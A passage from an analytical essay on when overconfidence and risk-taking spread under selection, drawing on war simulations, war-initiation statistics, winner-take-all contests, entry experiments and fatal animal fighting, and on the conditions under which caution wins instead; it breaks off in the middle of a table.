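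Leaders who escape the costs of war should therefore be more aggressive, even without false beliefs. In the simulation, the costs still matter because selection acts on states. A state that loses 40% of its resources becomes an easier target, whether or not its leader suffers personally.

### What the simulation leaves out

States in the simulation never come to a victim's aid on purpose. Suppose an aggressor with 100 units has a 57% chance of beating a state with 80. If another state as large and strong as the victim joins the defence, the aggressor has to split its forces, and its chance on each front drops to 36%. Johnson and colleagues accept that defensive alliances would reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They justify leaving them out on the grounds that joint attacks arise without coordination, whereas a joint defence requires commitments and tempts each member to leave the fighting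 to the others. That is a fair point about how alliances begin, but real states do make such commitments, and Johnson and colleagues cite NATO as one example.

The states also cannot learn. Johnson and colleagues expect that learning would only speed up the result, because states would copy the successful, who are overconfident. This is true if they copy the largest survivors. In the example with 3 provinces and even odds, a state that looked only at the empires would copy the bold strategy without seeing that nine in ten of the states that tried it had disappeared.

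States may also learn from their own wars. Nevin (1996), in *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences*, examined wars from 1495 to 1990 and found that the proportion of wars a nation initiated rose with successive victories and fell with successive defeats. Nations also waited longer to start a war after a defeat than after a victory. Such learning should make most unsuccessful overconfident states more cautious, but it would make the lucky ones even bolder.

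States in the simulation can grow only by conquest. Every province yields one unit per round whatever its owner does, so a state that avoids war cannot get ahead through trade or investment. Every province a state gains is also one that another state loses. Johnson and colleagues say that contests over unowned land or resources would favour overconfidence even more. The contest model, in which unclaimed resources go to waste, supports this claim. Allowing peaceful growth would have the opposite effect, because it would give cautious states a way to become strong.

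A run ended when only one state was left or after 50 rounds without fighting, and in most runs only one state remained. The final "median" in those runs is the confidence of that one state. This does not establish that overconfidence is evolutionarily stable, because the simulation has no mutation to introduce unbiased states into an overconfident population, and the last state has nobody left to fight. The real international system has never been reduced to a single state.

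Under the simulation's inheritance rule, a large overconfident state that loses its capital may break up into many small states that are all just as overconfident. The trait can therefore become more common when a state that carries it collapses. Johnson and colleagues compare overconfidence to an ideology that spreads even though many of its bearers die. Real successor states may not inherit a fallen empire's confidence, and a humiliating collapse might well make them less confident.

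The simulation is good evidence that overconfident states can come to dominate without needing to bluff, even if most of them fail along the way. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular state should want to be overconfident.

### Overconfidence in a wargame

Experiments can test the first link in this account, that overconfidence leads to attack. Johnson and colleagues cite one such experiment, *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and others. About 200 people played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among all the players.

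The players who went on to make unprovoked attacks had expected to come 60th on average, while those who avoided war had expected to come 75th. The average rank in a group of 200 is about 100, so both groups overestimated their rank, the attackers by about 40 places and the others by about 25.

Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Within each sex, the researchers found no relationship between testosterone in the players' saliva and their expected rank. In a similar crisis game, players with more testosterone were more aggressive, but men had about five times as much of it as women, so a comparison across both sexes cannot separate any effect of the hormone from the effects of other differences between the sexes.

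A randomized trial avoids this problem because the researchers decide who gets the hormone. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, men given testosterone did not differ detectably from men given a placebo in risk aversion, willingness to compete or six other measures. This result does not support the popular idea that testosterone makes men reckless. However, the trial did not measure overconfidence or attacks, and a single dose may not reproduce the effects of lifelong differences in testosterone.

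Confidence and attack were only correlated in the wargame, because nobody assigned players their confidence at random, and personality could produce both. *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression* (2007) reports that very narcissistic men in a simulated war game had more than ten times the odds of attacking. Narcissists tend to think highly of themselves, but they may also attack because they want to dominate or because they react badly to a slight. The same study found no sign that the personality traits it measured explained why men attacked more than women.

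The 2006 experiment's most important result for the question of selection is that players who stated the highest expectations before the game tended to do worst. This is stronger evidence than a link between overconfidence and poor results, because a poor result automatically makes a player look more overconfident. If players had then copied the highest scorers, confidence should have declined.

That is consistent with the simulation, in which the typical overconfident state may also do badly. The wargame had no equivalent of an empire that grows stronger with every conquest, so lucky attackers had less chance to make up for the failures of the rest. The wargame shows a plausible way for overconfidence to cause attacks, though these attacks did not seem to benefit the attackers.

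### How often attackers win

Real wars have larger stakes and much longer histories. If overconfidence is common among the states that start them, one might expect these states to lose often. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 interstate wars between 1815 and 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Two databases sometimes disagreed about who had won, so the figures here average their verdicts:

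| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Tie or other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Initiators won 55% of all 79 wars. After 1945 they failed to win two-thirds of the time, though many of these wars ended in a draw. Johnson and colleagues' 2011 claim that initiators have lost a majority of wars since 1945 is too strong on these figures.

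The results depend partly on who counts as the initiator. One database names the state that made the first major attack. Another names the state that took the first military action of any kind, a rule that makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mainly count the state that wanted to overturn the status quo as the initiator. By this rule, Egypt, Jordan and Syria initiated the Six-Day War of 1967, although Israel made the first major attack.

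The overall win rate ranges from 46% to 62% under the alternative rules, and it falls after 1900 under all of them. The postwar result barely changes if the initiator is defined as the state that made the first attack in strength. Using outcomes from the same database, initiators then have nine wins and eight losses instead of eight wins and nine losses, with six ties in both cases.

Initiators won more often in other counts. Lindley and Schildkraut cite Bueno de Mesquita, who found that initiators won 42 of 58 wars (72%) between 1815 and 1974. They also cite Wang and Ray's data on wars involving great powers, which go back to 1495. Initiators won 56%, 52% and 53% of these wars in the first three centuries, then 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth. After 1900, initiators' success therefore fell sharply across all large interstate wars but much less in those that involved great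 powers.

Later work has made the exact percentages less certain. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016) checked the 95 wars in a newer version of the main database. They found that more than 30% needed a revision to at least one key entry: whether the war belonged in the data, who took part, who started it or how it ended. With only 23 wars after 1945, a few such changes could move the postwar win rate by ten percentage points.

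In the introduction to *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) identifies 88 significant uses of force between states since 1945, including interventions as well as wars, and finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. In his earlier data on wars involving rising and great powers since 1648, initiators won about half their wars militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter, so military victory evidently overstates their success.

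All these figures are uncertain evidence of overconfidence. A state that starts a war and loses may have judged the odds correctly and lost a gamble it took knowingly, but Lindley and Schildkraut assume that it miscalculated. They reply that luck cannot explain a decline over time. That is true, but a growing willingness to fight at poor odds could explain it. They mention Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel as a possible case of a leader starting a war for political gains without expecting a military victory.

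The win rate also leaves out every dispute in which the weaker side gave way without a war. In the worked case of the Johnson-Fowler model, an overconfident player wins only 53% of its fights against unbiased rivals, compared with 50% for unbiased players fighting each other, but it also takes the resource without a fight in 41% of its meetings. A record of only the fights would show little difference between biased and unbiased players, although the overconfident one earns considerably more.

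Lebow's case studies probably contain both aggression and overconfidence. He finds that leaders often fail to weigh gains against costs before using force, and that in many cases nothing indicates that they tried to determine the balance of power. The states in the simulation work out their odds in every round and get them wrong only because they overrate themselves, so a leader who never works out the odds is closer to aggression than to overconfidence. Lebow also describes leaders who want to believe that their plans will succeed and avoid information that would disturb them, which fits overconfidence better.

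The war record is more useful for testing the simulation's assumption that nobody defends a victim. Other states joined the defender after the start in only 9 of Lindley and Schildkraut's 79 wars, so the assumption is usually accurate. The initiator won just 22% of those 9 wars. Outside intervention of any kind seems to be especially bad for powerful initiators. Initiators with at least three times their target's strength won 72% of the wars that no other state joined, but only 25% of the eight that others joined. The samples are small, but the wars in which defenders received help include both world wars, which destroyed the governments that started them.

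Allies also have more effect than their rarity suggests, because initiators may avoid victims whom others would defend. Lindley and Schildkraut cite research by Gartner and Siverson that supports this. A list of wars omits the attacks that alliances deterred, and it is more likely to include states too confident to be deterred.

Selection can act on overconfidence only if defeat removes either the state or its way of making decisions. In the simulation, a state can disappear after losing a few provinces, but Argentina survived losing the Falklands War in 1982 and Iraq survived losing the Gulf War in 1991. Lindley and Schildkraut find that states have kept starting wars at a roughly steady rate since about 1920, even though initiators win less often. If defeat rarely eliminates a state, and its leaders or their successors learn little from it, overconfidence can persist without bringing any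 advantage. Johnson and colleagues themselves suggest that overconfidence may have helped states in earlier centuries, when conquest cost less, and may now do little more than stop them from adjusting to the rising costs of war.

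## Risk-taking and optimism when only the top results are rewarded

In the simulation of fifty states, most bold states disappeared, and the survivors prospered because each conquest improved their odds in the next war. Risk-taking can spread without that advantage if a contest rewards only the best result or the best few. Patent races and the mating contests of some animals are close to this. Van Veelen and Nowak had such cases in mind when they noted that a trait could lower average results and still produce most of the top performers.

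Suppose ten contestants compete for one prize. Each can choose a safe project that yields 1, or a gamble that has a 0.3 chance of yielding 2 and otherwise yields nothing. The gamble yields 0.6 on average. The highest yield wins, and contestants who tie have equal chances.

If all ten play safe, each wins 10% of the time, but a contestant who switches to the gamble wins whenever it succeeds, which is 30% of the time. If all ten gamble, each again wins 10% of the time, and a contestant who switches to the safe project wins only if the other nine gambles all fail, which happens about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Gambling is the better choice whatever the others do, and choosing it doesn't require a false belief about the odds.

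Once everyone gambles, the contestants' average total yield falls from 10 to 6, and nobody has a better chance at the prize than before. But the best single result usually improves, because there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten gambles succeeds. An outsider who needs only one good result, such as a patient waiting for a new drug, may therefore benefit from the gambling even though it wastes most of the contestants' work.

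Contestants may also stop trying. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a 2002 model by Hvide in which competitors in a winner-take-all tournament choose the maximum risk and make no effort, whatever the gap between the prizes. If chance decides nearly everything, effort hardly affects who wins. The same review reports mixed evidence on who gambles most. Taylor (2003) found that leading fund managers took more risk when they faced interim reviews, although one might expect this of contestants who are behind. In an experiment by Vandegrift and Brown (2003), less able people chose risky strategies more often, but only in the simpler task.

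### When selection favours gamblers

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether winner-take-all contests would make a taste for risk spread through a population. In their main model, every player inherits a preference for one of several gambles. In each generation, players meet in random groups of m. The player with the best result in each group has m offspring, who all inherit its preference, and the other players have no offspring.

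With groups of ten and the gamble above, gamblers grow from 1% of the population to half in four generations, and to 99% in eight. Each player's luck is independent of everyone else's, so the gamblers never all fail at once. The result changes in smaller groups:

| Contestants per group | Equal share of wins | One gambler among safe players wins | One safe player among gamblers wins | Outcome of selection |
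|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 70% | Safe players take over |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 49% | Safe players take over |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 24% | Both types persist |
| 7 | 14% | 30% | 12% | Gamblers take over |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 4% | Gamblers take over |

In small groups, success depends on how often a player comes out ahead, and a riskier choice may do so more or less often than a safe one. Dekel and Scotchmer give an example in which players meet in pairs and have three choices, each yielding 1 on average. A mild gamble yields 1.5 with a chance of 2/3 and otherwise nothing, so it beats a certain 1 two-thirds of the time. A wilder gamble yields 2.5 with a chance of 1/3 and otherwise 0.25, so it beats the certain 1 only one-third of the time, but it beats the mild gamble in 5/9 of their meetings. Each choice therefore loses more often than it wins against one of the others, and the three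 can balance in a population where 3/7 prefer the mild gamble, 3/7 the wilder one and 1/7 the certain result. They did not establish whether that balance is stable.

In large groups, only the best possible results matter. Dekel and Scotchmer define one gamble as "tail dominating" another if it is more likely to exceed some level and at least as likely to exceed every higher level. In large enough groups, selection favours a gamble that tail dominates all the others, however low its average result. The group size needed depends on the gamble. One that beats the safe result only once in a thousand attempts can begin to spread among safe players only if groups have more than a thousand members.

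Dekel and Scotchmer find that selection for risk-taking is weaker when the whole population competes for a single prize than when it competes in small groups. Suppose some players get 1 or 2 with equal chances, while others get 0 or 2 with equal chances. In random groups of ten, somebody gets a 2 in all but one of every 1,024 groups, and ties at 2 favour neither type. The first type wins more of the remaining groups because 1 beats 0, so it slowly takes over. But if a single winner produces the entire next generation of a large population, that winner almost certainly has a 2, and its type depends on the tie-break. If rare mutations reintroduce the losing type, the population switches back and forth and spends about half its time as each type.

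A gamble can prevail in such a contest only if it can produce a result that the alternative never can. The gamble in the first example meets this condition because a safe project never yields 2. In that case, large populations with rare mutations consist of gamblers nearly all the time.

Dekel and Scotchmer asked whether this process could explain why men seem to take more risks than women. They mention a study of elephant seals in which fewer than 9% of males ever bred, but they call their evidence "at best indirect". Their theory also gives a reason for doubt, because they compare mating hierarchies among mammals to contests in small groups, where selection doesn't reliably favour the riskier choice.

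Gamblers can have an advantage even without a prize for the best. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) models a finite population with no such prize and finds that a newcomer with a lower and more variable payoff is sometimes more likely to take over than one with a higher and steadier payoff. When the gamble's two outcomes are equally likely, only a higher average helps. When one outcome is three times as likely as the other, variability can help or harm, depending on which one is more likely.

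### Entrepreneurs who think their projects are special

*Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) studies entrepreneurs who, unlike the gamblers in the previous models, do not know their odds. Each entrepreneur searches for a good option, and the quality of what she is looking at moves up and down at random with no upward trend. She pays a cost c per unit of time. When she quits, she keeps the best option she has found and gets an additional reward for ranking highly among all entrepreneurs.

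Every entrepreneur believes her own project has an upward trend of μ. She knows the others believe the same about theirs, but she thinks they are wrong. Given this belief, her best policy is to quit when her current option falls too far below her best one. The more optimistic she is, the larger the setback she tolerates.

The effect is easiest to calculate without the reward for rank. An entrepreneur then quits after a setback of

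d = σ² ln(c/(c − μ)) / (2μ)

where σ² measures how quickly quality fluctuates. For an accurate entrepreneur, this becomes σ²/(2c). The true average value of the best option found also equals d, and the average search takes d²/σ². With σ² = 20 and c = 1, the results are:

| Believed trend (μ) | Average best option (d) | Average search cost | Average net result | Chance of an option worth 50 or more |
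|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 20.1 | 20.2 | −0.1 | 8.3% |

Optimists find better options because they search for longer, although the projects they search through are no better than anyone else's. Howes and colleagues prove that this also holds when entrepreneurs are rewarded for rank. If everyone becomes more optimistic, the whole distribution of discoveries improves, and its variance rises because those near the top gain most. The proof requires limits on both optimism and the reward for rank, since otherwise entrepreneurs would never stop searching.

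Howes and colleagues call such delusions "productive", but they are counting discoveries without subtracting search costs. An entrepreneur with accurate beliefs stops searching at the point that is best for her, so an optimist facing the same competitors cannot do better on average after search costs. Society may still gain if other people benefit from the discoveries.

The model compares economies with different fixed levels of optimism and contains no selection. Whether optimism would spread depends on which results are rewarded. Optimism would decline if people copied those with the best net results on average, but it would grow if they noticed only the most spectacular discoveries and copied whoever made them. If half the entrepreneurs are accurate and half believe in a trend of 0.5, the optimists make 80% of the discoveries worth at least 50 and 94% of those worth at least 100.

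The same behaviour can again arise without false beliefs. Howes and colleagues compare overconfidence to a private subsidy for persistence. In the example, a subsidy of 28% of search costs would make an entrepreneur with accurate beliefs search exactly as long as one who believes there is a trend of 0.5.

Howes and colleagues also compare countries to see whether entrepreneurship is associated with confidence or with willingness to take risks. Across 50 countries, the share of people who say they have the ability to start a business is the strongest predictor of entrepreneurship, with a standardised coefficient of 0.56. Willingness to take risks has a coefficient of 0.06 across 33 countries, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Countries with more entrepreneurship also have more unequal incomes. These correlations fit the model, but people may gain confidence by running a business,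 and believing that one can start a business is not necessarily overconfidence.

Optimism does worse when survival depends on accurate forecasts. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) simulates investors who must predict an uncertain event and are more likely to survive the closer they come to its true probability. Overconfident investors interpret each signal in the way that best fits what they already believe, and underconfident investors do the opposite. The underconfident investors do better unless the event is highly predictable. Investors who use the population's average belief to interpret their own signals do best of all.

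### Overconfidence and market entry

Howes and colleagues keep the number of entrepreneurs fixed, but confidence might also affect how many people start a business. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested this in an experiment with eight groups. In each round, participants learned how many entrants a market could support (two, four, six or eight) and decided simultaneously whether to enter. Entrants ranked within that capacity shared $50, with more for higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of two, first place earned $33 and second place earned $17. The entrants' total profit was zero if they exceeded the capacity by five, and negative if they exceeded it by more.

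The experimenters assigned ranks at random in half the rounds and based them on participants' scores on puzzles or a quiz about sports and current events in the other half. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general taste for risk should have affected both equally. More people entered when ranks depended on skill, which suggests that they expected to outrank the others.

Participants might instead have entered because they expected few competitors, so Camerer and Lovallo paid them $1 for each correct forecast of the number of entrants. If ten people enter a market with a capacity of four, they lose $1 each on average, so anyone who predicts ten entrants and still enters to make money must expect to do better than the average entrant. The forecasts indicated that people entered mainly because they overrated their relative skill, and to a lesser extent because they underestimated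 the number of competitors.

Entry was highest in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that their earnings would depend on skill. Together, these entrants lost money in most rounds. They seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers also considered themselves good at quizzes, an error that Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect.

Six of the eight groups consisted only of men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of more entry when ranks depended on skill. Volunteering for a contest of skill made people less likely to enter, mainly because the women who volunteered did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly stayed out more often. A second experiment, in which participants added numbers, found no effect of either skill-based ranks or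 volunteering.

The difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Jason Collins's online textbook chapter on overconfidence describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard. Similarly, people tend to rate themselves above others on easy tasks and below others on hard ones.

Grieco and Hogarth propose that people enter too often because they like to bet on uncertain odds when the uncertainty concerns something they feel competent at, and not because they are overconfident. Their experiment supports this. It also found reference group neglect, so that part of Camerer and Lovallo's result has held up better. The original experiment is good evidence that overplacement can produce excess entry, but later work suggests that it does so only for some groups and some tasks.

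### Reasoning biased towards larger, later rewards

Large rewards can favour optimism even when players aren't competing for a single prize. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, study the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take 80% of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player, or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass.

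In the six-step version, the second player gets 12.8 by taking at the last step and only 6.4 by passing, so should take. The first player can foresee this and should take one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so two fully rational players stop at the first step with 0.4 and 0.1. Two players who each aim for their own highest possible payoff reach the last step and get 3.2 and 12.8.

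Saponara and colleagues let players differ in how many steps of this reasoning they perform, with a probability ε of error at each step. An unbiased player's errors go in either direction, a positively biased player's errors are always towards stopping later, and a negatively biased player's errors are always towards stopping earlier. The 100 players imitate one another, and a parameter β sets how strongly they favour higher payoffs. If somebody else earns 10 more, a player copies them 65% of the time when β is 0.063 and 98% of the time when it is 0.4.

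| Steps in the game | Selection strength (β) | Error rate (ε) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Near 0 | 0.06 or 0.19 | All strategies are about equally common |
| 6 | At least 0.4 | 0.19 | Everyone is positively biased |
| 6 | At least 1 | 0.06 | More than 60% are positively biased |
| 4 | 0.063 | Any | The three kinds of reasoning are about equally common |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.11 to 0.20 | More than half are positively biased |
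| 8 | 0.063 | 0.05 to 0.20 | More than half are positively biased, and everyone is between 0.14 and 0.17 |

The bias therefore evolves only in a long game with large later rewards, some selection and a moderate error rate. At higher error rates, all reasoning about an opponent becomes harmful, and players who do none of it become more common. These players can also persist alongside biased ones. In a very large population with an error rate of 0.19, the two types settle at 40% and 60%. Fully rational players who stop immediately never take over.

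The error rates of 0.19 and 0.06 best fit two experiments with human players, one at Japanese universities and one at American universities. But the best fit to the American data also has weaker selection, and the most common biased strategy makes up only about 18% of the population, compared with 51% for the Japanese data.

Before the last step, passing halves a player's payoff if the opponent takes next, but quadruples it if the opponent also passes and the player then takes. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the opponent will also pass is more than one in seven. An accurate player who knew how often opponents made mistakes might well pass. The players in this model cannot weigh these odds, because they respond to one guess at a time about when the opponent will stop. As in the contest model, the bias makes up for a limited decision rule. Saponara and colleagues acknowledge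 that risk-taking might explain the same behaviour.

### Overconfident players who sustain cooperation

In the centipede game, biased players can leave each other much better off than rational ones would. In *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players*, Szolnoki and Chen (2018) find another benefit to the group. Their players occupy a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (slightly more than 1) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. An overconfident player overrates its own payoff by a fraction α, so it is less likely to copy others.

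Suppose T is 1.1 and α is 0.2. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, and a neighbouring defector who also has three earns 3.3. With the level of chance in most of Szolnoki and Chen's simulations, the two are this likely to copy each other's strategy when they compare payoffs:

| | Accurate players | Overconfident players | Underconfident players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator copies defector | 95% | 5% | Over 99% |
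| Defector copies cooperator | 5% | Under 0.01% | 97% |

Overconfidence makes both changes rarer, but it reduces the spread of defection far more because defection was spreading so easily. Clusters of cooperators can then persist. In the simulations with these values of T and α, cooperation dies out among accurate players and survives among overconfident ones.

Overconfident players also eventually take over the whole population, largely because they resist copying anyone else. The model's rules make this outcome almost inevitable. Overconfidence here amounts to stubbornness, and the model doesn't show whether a group would benefit from members who start fights or take gambles.

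Overconfidence promotes cooperation only when players keep the same neighbours, because defectors always win when players meet at random. The overconfidence must also be moderate, since players who overrate themselves too much stop changing altogether. The benefit disappears when chance has too much influence on whom people copy. A population of underconfident players also cooperates more than an accurate one, though less than an overconfident one, because their readiness to copy others helps cooperation spread more than it helps defection.

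## Conditions under which caution wins

In most of the models discussed so far, a competitor could suffer at worst an injury, a lost province or a low payoff. Some conflicts can destroy a competitor, ending its chance to win any later prize. Even a small chance of destruction can then outweigh a valuable prize.

### Putting a price on destruction

Let p be the chance that a conflict destroys a competitor, and let V be the value of survival, meaning everything the competitor could expect to gain later. The cost of conflict is then c = pV. If survival is worth 100 times the prize r, then r/c = 1/(100p), and the Johnson-Fowler model's thresholds for r/c can be restated as thresholds for p. With two-point errors, overconfidence is the only equilibrium if r/c is above 3/2, or p is below 1/150 (about 0.67%). Underconfident populations are stable if r/c is below 1/3, or p is above 3%.

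| Value of survival, in prizes | Overconfidence is the only equilibrium (two-point errors) | Overconfidence gives way to underconfidence (normal errors of size 1) | Underconfident populations are stable (two-point errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | p below 6.7% | p = 13% | p above 30% |
| 100 | p below 0.67% | p = 1.3% | p above 3% |
| 1,000 | p below 0.067% | p = 0.13% | p above 0.3% |

These figures assume that the winner and the loser face the same danger. If only the loser is in danger, and survival is worth 100 prizes, overconfidence remains the only equilibrium up to 1% instead of 0.67%, and the 3% threshold does not change.

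With the errors and strengths of the worked case, overconfident competitors fight in 48% of their meetings. At a 0.67% chance of being destroyed per conflict, about 27% of them would be destroyed within 100 meetings. Selection still favours them over more timid competitors in the same population, who win fewer prizes. In an underconfident population with two-point errors, two competitors never claim the same resource, so conflict destroys nobody, but 48% of resources go unclaimed.

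### Fights to the death

The risk of destruction deters competitors only if they have a future to lose. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled the opposite case in a 1990 study of fatal fighting. According to Leimar and McNamara's *Game theory in biology* (2023), the main insight is that deadly contests should evolve when winning now is worth a great deal compared with any later reproduction.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that two animals are in a fight that will kill the loser. An animal that leaves keeps its future, worth V. One that stays has a chance q of winning the prize r and keeping its future as well. It should stay if q(r + V) is greater than V, or

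q > V / (r + V)

If an animal's future is worth 100 times as much as the prize, it should stay and fight only if it is at least 99% sure of winning. If its future is worth as much as the prize, it needs a 50% chance, and if its future is worth a tenth of the prize, 9% is enough. An animal with no future should fight whatever the odds, because it gains nothing by leaving.

The result is similar in the contest model. With two-point errors, overconfidence is the only equilibrium if every loser dies, winners escape unharmed, and the prize is worth more than the loser's future.

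Several insects and spiders fit this description. At most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, and the queens fight to the death even though they are probably relatives. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight over the females there, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* describes deadly fights among male wasps that live only five to eight days in the field. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are hard to find, and researchers successfully fitted a related model to data on whether these contests ended in lethal injury or retreat.

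Maynard Smith and Price argued in 1973 that animals avoid dangerous fighting because their rivals would retaliate. Leimar and McNamara conclude from the cases above that an animal's prospects of later reproduction matter more than the threat of retaliation. The history of animal weapons supports this conclusion. In many species, small and dangerous weapons evolved into large ones that serve mainly for display and pushing contests, but the stings of honeybee queens and the mandibles of male fig wasps remain efficient at killing.

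A rule that prevents fights can leave some competitors with nothing to lose by fighting. For example, if intruders always gave way to territory owners, an animal that never owned a territory would lose every contest. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that selection will not make such an animal respect the rule if reproduction depends mainly on winning contests. He called this the desperado effect.

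Dangerous fights also don't seem to make animals more careful in choosing their opponents. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, pooled 80 measurements from 36 species. They found that animals in species with dangerous contests consistently fought until they reached their own limit, whatever the rival's strength. They had expected these animals to size up their rivals and leave when they were the weaker side. Species with less dangerous contests showed no consistent pattern. They suggest that dangerous fights evolve where losing or fleeing would greatly reduce an animal's reproduction, so it has to fight any opponent. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, and they had to estimate the danger from traits such as the use of weapons, but it agrees with the fatal-fighting model. Both imply that dangerous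 fighting favours caution only if backing down does an animal less harm.

### Hazards that do not need a rival

A drug company that launches a poorly tested product may ruin itself whether or not a competitor launches one too. Such a hazard favours caution more than an equally large danger from conflict does, because conflict occurs only when a rival also makes a claim.

With normal errors of size 1, a claim against a rival who looks equally strong is worth 0.652r − 0.5c to an unbiased competitor, where c counts at half its value because the rival stays out half the time. If every claim also carries an expected loss of h, the claim is worth

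0.652r − 0.5c − h

Overconfidence pays if this value is positive. Suppose that survival is worth 100 prizes and that a conflict has a 1% chance of destroying each side. The cost of conflict then equals one prize, and the claim is worth 0.652 − 0.5 = 0.152 prizes, so overconfidence spreads. If the 1% chance comes with the claim itself and conflicts are harmless, the claim is worth 0.652 − 1 = −0.348 prizes, and underconfidence spreads. When both dangers are present, a larger hazard leaves less room for danger from conflict:

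| Chance that a claim destroys the claimant | Overconfidence pays if the chance of destruction in a conflict is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30% |
| 0.2% | 0.90% |
| 0.4% | 0.50% |
| 0.6% | 0.10% |
| 0.66% or more | Never |

With two-point errors, the weight of the cost of conflict depends on the direction of the bias. In the formulas in Johnson and Fowler's supplement, the weight is a quarter when an unbiased competitor becomes slightly underconfident and three-quarters when it becomes slightly overconfident, which again averages a half. A hazard counts in full in both directions. An overconfident population is then stable if r is greater than 3c/2 + 2h. If conflicts are harmless and survival is worth 100 prizes, the hazard must stay below 0.5% for overconfidence to be stable.

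Caution also makes conflict less dangerous. As competitors become more timid, a claimant is less likely to face a rival, so underconfident competitors still have good reason to claim resources from much weaker rivals. But a hazard is just as great even if every rival stays out. If it exceeds 1% in this example, the expected loss from a claim exceeds the value of the prize even for a competitor with no rivals, and the best policy is never to claim anything.

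### Who bears the loss

So far, the hazard has harmed only the claimant. A loss that falls equally on all competitors has no effect on which strategy spreads, because selection in the replicator equation depends only on differences in payoff. In the worked case of the contest model, an overconfident player earns 0.188 more than an unbiased one. If a disaster takes 0.5 from everybody, the difference is still 0.188, and overconfidence spreads as fast as before.

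In the contest model, the damage from conflict can favour caution even though both sides suffer it, because selection acts across the whole population. When two firms ruin each other in a price war, other firms gain on both of them, so selection works against the habits that led to the war.

Severe injuries from fighting do not protect caution if competitors compare themselves only with the rival they have just met. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021), in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, study populations whose members copy their opponent if the opponent did better. A Hawk always does better than a Dove it meets, so Doves become Hawks and never the reverse. When two Hawks injure each other, neither has a reason to switch. With a resource of 2 and an injury of 4, everyone becomes a Hawk and averages −1, instead of the 0.5 that the usual mixture of Hawks and Doves earns. A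 larger injury would not slow the change. Hawk also replaces the strategy of fighting only for what one already owns, which settles most disputes peacefully in other versions of the game.

Many disasters do the most harm to the competitor that causes them and somewhat less to everyone else. Suppose that conflicts are harmless and survival is worth 100 prizes, but each claim has a 1% chance of destroying the claimant. The expected loss is one prize, which is more than the 0.652 prizes the claimant can expect to gain, so selection works against overconfidence. Now suppose that the same disaster also does 40% as much damage to every other competitor. The claimant's loss relative to the others falls to 0.6 prizes, which is less than its expected gain, so bolder competitors spread even though the disaster does more total harm. In this example, the direction of selection reverses when the damage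 to each of the others is more than 35% of the damage to the claimant.

A competitor that calculated its own expected payoff would still stay out, since its own loss has not changed. Foresight can therefore produce caution where selection cannot. But selection will not remove competitors that lack foresight, and may even favor them.

If a disaster destroys all competitors, no cautious survivors remain to take over, and selection ends. The historical record is also a poor guide to such disasters, because anyone who studies it belongs to a population that has escaped them so far, whether its boldness was safe or it was just lucky.

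When a competitor is a group, losses can also fall unevenly between the leaders who decide whether to fight and their followers. Hunt and colleagues examined what happens when followers share in that decision. In their main example, leaders gain more from fighting and suffer less, and groups play Hawk 66% of the time when leaders decide alone. As followers gain influence, leaders at first compensate by voting for war more often, so the rate does not change. The model's equations imply that this stops working once a follower has about 22% as much influence as a leader. By about 54%, the followers, who outnumber the leaders, get the 44% rate that suits them.

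Shared decisions favour peace in this model only because leaders have an advantage over followers. If leaders bear more of the losses than followers, giving followers a say makes groups more aggressive. Female banded mongooses often lead their groups into fights, where they gain opportunities to mate and are less likely than males to die. Conflict between groups is frequent and violent. This pattern fits the model, although evidence from one species cannot rule out other explanations.

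### How soon disaster strikes

Even a disaster that ruins only its cause may come too late to help cautious rivals. Suppose that a bold firm has a 2% chance of ruin each year, and that if it survives long enough, its cautious rivals leave the market for good. The outcome depends on how long that takes and on how many bold firms try:

| Years needed for a lasting lead | Chance that one bold firm survives | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
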